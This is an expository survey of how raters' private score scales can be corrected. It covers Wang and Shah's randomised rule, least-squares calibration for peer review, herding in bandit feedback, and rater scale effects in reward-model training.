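Judges who choose between two answers may differ in how sensitive they are to quality. People who give scores may also differ in where their scale starts and how evenly it is spaced. For example, one reviewer might never go below 6 out of 10, while another gives most papers a 3. Researchers call this use of a private scale *miscalibration*. They usually model rater $j$'s score for item $i$ as $f_j(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the item's true value and $f_j$ is an unknown, strictly increasing function.

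Each $f_j$ preserves the order of the items that rater $j$ has scored, so the difficulty is in comparing items scored by different raters. When every film had its own unknown distortion, no amount of feedback could show which film was better. A rater's distortion is easier to deal with because the same rater can score several items, and the learner can assign items to raters at random.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

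The simplest correction assumes that raters differ only in leniency, so $f_j(x) = x + b_j$, and subtracts each rater's average score. This also removes any real difference in average quality between the batches the raters received. A reviewer who happens to get five strong papers looks lenient, and the correction lowers all five scores.

*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard deviation of 1.2 points for paper quality in its simulations, taken from the review scores of ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. The average quality of five random papers then has a standard deviation of $1.2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.54$. Subtracting each reviewer's average score helps only if leniency varies among reviewers by more than roughly that amount.

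A richer model lets raters stretch the scale as well as shift it, $f_j(x) = a_jx + b_j$ with $a_j > 0$, and the correction also divides by the standard deviation of each rater's scores. The estimate of that standard deviation is typically off by about a third with five scores, and it can't be computed from one. If the true scale is curved, a line fitted to a reviewer's scores for average papers can be badly wrong for the best papers, which matter most for acceptance.

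John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, wrote, "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote him to illustrate that there may be too few scores to estimate each rater's parameters. Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, also link his remark to a shortage of data, since each conference reviewer typically handles one to six papers.

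### A rule that beats guessing on every scale

Many researchers have concluded that if the scales can have any increasing shape, only each rater's ranking is useful. Wang and Shah show that the scores contain more information than that. Their basic case rests on four premises:

- Two items have different true values, $x_+ > x_-$.
- Two raters have strictly increasing scales $f_1$ and $f_2$. An adversary who knows the learner's rule may choose the values and the scales.
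- A fair coin decides which rater scores which item, and the adversary can't influence the coin.
- The learner sees both scores, knows who gave them, and has to name the better item.

Each rater scores only one item, so a learner that relies on rankings has none to use and can only guess. The question is whether some rule is right more than half the time for every choice of values and scales.

The adversary can keep any deterministic rule from being right more than half the time. If the learner always picks the item with the higher score, the adversary chooses values between 0 and 1 and the scales $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = x+1$. Rater 2's item then always scores higher, but it is the better item only half the time. Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scoring item for some pair of scores under some assignment. The adversary then gives both raters the same scale and chooses item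 values that produce those scores. The rule is wrong under that assignment, so it is right at most half the time.

Wang and Shah therefore use a randomised rule. Let $d$ be the difference between the two scores, and let $w$ be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(d) = d/(1+d)$. The learner picks the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1+w(d)}{2}$$

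and the other item otherwise. It trusts the higher score more as the difference grows, but never completely.

To see why this works, let $D$ be rater 1's score minus rater 2's, and let $W(D)$ be the probability that the learner names rater 1's item. This is $(1+w(D))/2$ if $D$ is positive, $(1-w(-D))/2$ if $D$ is negative, and one half if $D$ is zero, so $W$ is strictly increasing. The coin gives $D$ one of two values:

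$$A = f_1(x_+) - f_2(x_-) \quad\text{if rater 1 has the better item,}$$
$$B = f_1(x_-) - f_2(x_+) \quad\text{if rater 2 has it.}$$

Subtracting gives

$$A - B = \big[f_1(x_+)-f_1(x_-)\big] + \big[f_2(x_+)-f_2(x_-)\big] > 0,$$

because both scales are increasing. The learner is right with probability $W(A)$ in the first case and $1-W(B)$ in the second, so its overall chance of being right is

$$\tfrac12 W(A) + \tfrac12\big(1-W(B)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(W(A)-W(B)\big) > \tfrac12 .$$

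For example, let the true values be 0.8 and 0.2 and the scales be $f_1(x) = 0.6+0.4x$ and $f_2(x) = 0.4x$. If rater 1 has the better item, the scores are 0.92 and 0.08, the difference is 0.84, and the learner is right with probability 0.728. If rater 2 has the better item, the scores are 0.68 from rater 1 and 0.32 from rater 2. The worse item now has the higher score, and the learner is right with probability 0.368. The average over the two cases is 0.548. Always picking the higher score would be right half the time, since rater 1's score is always higher.

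### The two-envelope problem

The argument is a version of an old puzzle. Someone writes two different numbers on slips of paper and shows you one at random. You have to say whether it is the larger. It seems impossible to do better than guessing unless you know how they chose the numbers.

Thomas Cover's 1987 solution is to draw a random threshold $Z$ from a distribution that can produce values in any interval, and to answer "larger" if the number is above $Z$. If $Z$ falls between the two numbers, the answer is right whichever envelope is open. Otherwise, it is right half the time. The chance of being right is therefore one half plus half the probability that $Z$ falls between the numbers.

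In the rating problem the two numbers are $A$ and $B$, and the coin flip that assigns the items also determines which envelope the learner opens. Seeing the larger number means that rater 1 has the better item. With $w(d) = d/(1+d)$, the learner's rule is the same as drawing a random threshold with distribution function $W$. In the example, the threshold falls between 0.36 and 0.84 with probability 0.096, and the gain is half of that, 0.048.

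### How small the gain can be

The gain is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. If rater 1's scale were $10 + 0.4x$ instead of $0.6 + 0.4x$, the learner would be right only 50.1% of the time. If scores always lie strictly between 0 and 1, the learner can use $w(d) = d$, which raises its chance of being right in the example from 0.548 to 0.62. The gain is then a quarter of $A-B$, so if each rater would score the two items only 0.02 apart, the gain is 0.01.

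A rule that protects against arbitrary scales loses accuracy when the raters are well calibrated. Wang and Shah simulated items with values between 0 and 1, using $w(d) = d/(1+d)$. When both raters reported the true values, the rule was right a little over 60% of the time, whereas picking the higher score is always right. When one rater added 1 to every score, the rule was right about 55% of the time and picking the higher score 50%. If there is reason to think the scales are similar, a learner should rely more on the higher score.

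Random assignment is essential. The learner is right with probability 0.728 when the lenient rater scores the better item and 0.368 when the other rater does, and only the fair coin guarantees that the average is above one half. If the lenient rater got the better item in fewer than about 37% of cases, the rule would do worse than guessing. This could happen if lenient reviewers tended to volunteer for weak papers. Conferences usually match papers to reviewers by expertise, but they could still toss a coin to choose between two equally suitable reviewers.

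### More raters and more items

In an *A/B test*, half of $m$ raters score one version of something, such as a web page, and the other half score the other version. Wang and Shah prove that, however many raters there are, the mean score, the median and a count of pairwise wins each do no better than guessing in some cases. The mean fails, for example, when the true values lie between 0 and 1 and the raters add 0, 1, 2 and so on to them, except for the last, who adds $m(m-1)/2$. With 100 raters that is 4,950, more than all the other offsets together, so the version this rater scores has the higher mean, whichever version is better. Wang and Shah's method pairs the raters at random, applies the randomised rule to each pair and takes a majority vote, which is right more than half the time in every case.

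The negative result is narrower than it seems, because the offsets in its counterexample grow with the number of raters. If raters are a random sample from a fixed population and scores are bounded, each version's average score converges to a point on the population's average scale. That scale is increasing, so the better version gets the higher average if the test is large enough. With 40 raters, half using each of the two scales in the example above, choosing the version with the higher average is right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for the majority vote of randomised guesses.

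Wang and Shah also apply the rule to rankings of many items where each reviewer scores one pair. The learner starts with an order that agrees with every reviewer's ranking. Where two neighbouring items could swap places without contradicting any reviewer, it applies the randomised rule to scores from two different reviewers to choose their order. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to get the whole order right than any method that uses only the rankings. In their simulations, it also ordered fewer pairs wrongly, but the improvement was smaller when there were many items because the method only swaps neighbours.

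### Calibrating through shared items

Between a fixed formula and arbitrary scales there is a middle way. Tan and colleagues let the user state what is known about each scale, for instance that it is a straight line, or convex, or just increasing. They then look for true values and scales that explain all the scores with as little noise as possible. In their model, a reviewer perceives an item's quality with some error and reports it on a private scale:

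$$y_{ij} = f_j(x_i + \varepsilon_{ij}) .$$

*Least-squares calibration* chooses the $x_i$ and the $f_j$ to minimise the sum of all the $\varepsilon_{ij}^2$.

Instead of searching over functions, the learner can look for the perceived values $x_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$, one for each review. If the scale is increasing, a reviewer's perceived values must be in the same order as the scores. If the scale is a straight line, the differences between them must be proportional to the differences in score. All these conditions are linear, so standard software solves the problem in seconds. Tan and colleagues also set a minimum distance between perceived values, because otherwise giving every item the same value would fit any scores perfectly. For increasing scales and fixed true values, finding the perceived values is an isotonic regression with this minimum spacing.

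If the error were added after each rater's scale is applied, so that $y_{ij} = f_j(x_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}$, fitting arbitrary increasing scales would be a version of *matrix seriation*, which has no known efficient solution.

Calibration works only if the reviewers' assignments overlap enough. Suppose Ann gives two papers 2 and 6, and Ben gives the same papers 5 and 7. If both use straight-line scales without noise, Ben's score is always 4 plus half of Ann's, so a third paper that Ben scores at 6 would get a 4 from Ann. The learner can then treat Ann and Ben as a single reviewer who has read all their papers, and merge that combined reviewer with any other who shares at least two of those papers. One shared paper isn't enough to determine both the shift and the stretch between two scales.

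Tan and colleagues prove that the scores determine all the true values, up to a common shift and stretch, if and only if this merging produces a group that has read every paper. If the merging stops before then, the organisers can ask reviewers in one group to score two papers from another. The theorem applies only when the scales are straight lines and the scores contain no noise.

They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated papers and 1,000 simulated reviewers, and looked for the best 10% of papers. Each reviewer had a straight-line scale and five papers. They also tested it on grades that students at the University of Hamburg gave one another's homework. There they looked for the best half, using the teaching assistants' average grade as the true value. The table gives the percentage of selected items that were truly in the best 10% or the best half.

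| Method | Simulated, no noise | Simulated, noisy | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40.0 | 39.2 | 80.9 |
| Quadratic program (Roos and others) | 97.1 | 69.2 | 80.3 |
| Bayesian model (Ge and others) | 76.2 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Least squares, increasing scales | 91.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| Least squares, straight-line scales | 100 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The large gains in the simulations almost disappeared with real grades, perhaps because the simulated reviewers differed more in their scales than real graders do. The straight-line version beat the plain average by 1.3 points on the real grades, and every other correction did worse than the average. The method does tolerate a wrong assumption about the scales fairly well. When all the simulated reviewers had random curved scales and there was no noise, the straight-line version was only 4 points behind the version for increasing scales.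 In mixed groups, a version that knew which reviewers had straight-line scales did best.

### Scales known from other sources

A conference could also learn a reviewer's scale from earlier conferences. Ding and colleagues assume that it has this information and illustrate the benefit with simulations. In the example with scales of $0.6+0.4x$ and $0.4x$, a learner given both scales recovers the true values of 0.8 and 0.2 regardless of who scores which item, so it is always right instead of 54.8% of the time. Noise in the scores weakens this advantage, because inverting the scales multiplies the noise by 2.5.

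Calibration can also reveal who wrote a review. Some conferences publish all scores and decisions but keep reviewers anonymous. If one reviewer is known to be strict and the conference accepts the paper with the lower score, an observer can infer that the strict reviewer gave that score. Ding and colleagues study this problem for two reviewers and two papers. In their remedy, which is related to randomised response, the conference makes, with some probability, the decision that would be right if the reviewers had swapped papers. This protects the reviewers, but the conference sometimes accepts the worse paper. The observer's error rises in proportion to the conference's up to a point, after which more randomness adds no protection.

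### Raters who see earlier ratings

So far each rater has scored independently, but on many websites people see earlier ratings before giving their own. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which a forum post was more likely to get upvotes if the site gave it one as soon as it appeared. They study a bandit learner that sees only users' reports of their experiences. A user of option $a$ has a good experience with probability $\mu_a$, and the report depends on both $\mu_a$ and the option's history.

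In their first model, only the average of the earlier reports matters. For example, the chance of a positive report might be

$$w\mu_a + (1-w)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of positive reports so far and $w$ is the weight of the user's own experience. Each new report pulls $\rho$ towards this value, so $\rho$ settles where the two are equal, which is at $\rho = \mu_a$. This kind of herding doesn't bias the average in the long run, but it can make learning much slower. If $w$ is above one half, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ reports, as it does for honest ones. If $w = 0.25$, the upper bound on the error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many reports.

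For a general rule $F(\mu_a,\rho)$, the average $\rho$ may settle at a value other than $\mu_a$. A learner that knows $F$ can then estimate $\mu_a$ by solving $F(\hat\mu,\rho) = \rho$ for $\hat\mu$. Tang and Ho build an upper-confidence-bound algorithm on this, with wider intervals to allow for the slower convergence. For any fixed set of options, its regret grows only like a power of $\log T$, provided that any change in $\rho$ changes $F$ by a smaller amount. If $F$ responds more strongly, there may be several values at which the average can settle. The learner can still infer $\mu_a$ from whichever value it reaches, but Tang and Ho have no bound on how long this takes.

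In their second model, the number of earlier reports matters too. Users give their own experience the weight of $m$ reports, so after $n$ reports the chance of a positive one is

$$\frac{m\mu_a + n\rho}{m+n} .$$

Later users rely very little on their own experience, so chance variation in the early reports permanently affects the average. The average still converges, but to a random limit, which has a Beta distribution with parameters $m\mu_a$ and $m(1-\mu_a)$. With $m = 10$ and $\mu_a = 0.6$, this limit has a standard deviation of 0.15. If a second film has a mean of 0.5, there is a 32% chance that it ends up with the higher average, even after infinitely many reports on both.

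Using the entire sequence of reports instead of the average doesn't help. The weight of a user's own experience in report $n$ is of order $m/n$, so the information in that report about $\mu_a$ is of order $m^2/n^2$, and the total over all reports is finite. In the example, infinitely many reports give about as much information as eleven honest ones. Tang and Ho conclude that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than $T$ in this model.

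They suggest hiding the earlier ratings from some users. If people who see no ratings report honestly, the algorithm only needs to hide the ratings from the first $T^{\alpha}$ users, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and then stay with the option it chose most often. With $\alpha = 0.75$, this affects about 5,600 of 100,000 users. But hiding ratings isn't always possible. For example, police officers who know that an area has a high recorded crime rate may stop more people there, and their reports then confirm the record.

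*Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (2024) extends this line of work to learners that use features of the options and treats the strength of herding as a hidden variable that affects the feedback.

### Rater scales in training language systems

Before developers trained language models on human scores at scale, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much imperfect ratings would matter. They trained translation systems with reinforcement learning, using BLEU, an automatic score between 0 and 1 for similarity to a reference translation, as the true reward $s$. They distorted it in three ways:

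- Coarse ratings rounded the score to a few levels. With at least six levels the system improved as much as with exact scores, and it still improved with only two.
- Noisy ratings varied around the true score. When the variance matched that of real raters, the improvement fell by about 30%.
- Skewed ratings replaced $s$ by $s^{\rho}$, with $\rho > 1$ for harsh raters and $\rho < 1$ for generous ones. Most values of $\rho$ left at least 90% of the improvement. At $\rho = 4$, which turns 0.3 into 0.008, it fell by 35% for translation from Chinese.

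Nguyen and colleagues used the same $\rho$ for all the ratings in a run, so their simulated raters shared one distortion. With $\rho = 0.5$ for some raters and $\rho = 2$ for others, a translation worth 0.38 would be rated 0.62 or 0.14 depending on who rated it. These differences would have added noise, which did more damage in their tests than coarseness or skew.

Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a rater's constant shift cancels when the same person judges both answers. The stretch in the rater's scale does not cancel, and remains as a difference in sensitivity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the common practice of giving each annotator one sensitivity parameter, which stays the same in every context. Comparisons also have to be less biased than ratings to have an advantage. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human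 Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) shows that if both have similar bias and uncertainty, learning from comparisons needs at least as many samples as learning from ratings in a simple bandit problem. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* considers bandits that learn from biased comparisons, starting with the case where the learner knows each evaluator's bias.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, returns to shift and stretch for reward models. The data are scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people gave to language models' answers. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences provides a common yardstick $\hat r$, so the raters don't need to have scored the same answers. Each rater's score is modelled as $\alpha_j\hat r + \beta_j$ plus noise. To avoid the errors that come from fitting a line to a few ratings, Raj moves each rater's estimates towards the average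 of all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true parameter between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the estimate. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. A rater with few ratings has a large $V_j$ and therefore stays close to the average.

With one line for all raters, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line to each rater reduced it to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3. Without shrinkage, the separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line. With shrinkage, they did worse than the common line at three ratings per person but better from five. Most of the improvement came from the offsets $\beta_j$, and part of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so much of what the method learns is how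 high each person tends to score.

The remaining error is large, probably because people also disagree about the answers and don't always agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests treating a person's two scores for the same answer as consistent if they differ by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Correcting for each person's scale can't remove such differences.

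Calibration also left the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged at 68.3%, as any increasing transform does, so it can help only where the size of a score matters. When Raj applied the method to coherence scores grouped by prompt instead of by rater, it more than doubled the error for two of the four language models on which he had built reward models. Even on the original data, shrinkage made results worse for 28% of raters. Raters with few ratings and a truly unusual scale are especially at risk, because the method treats them as nearly average.
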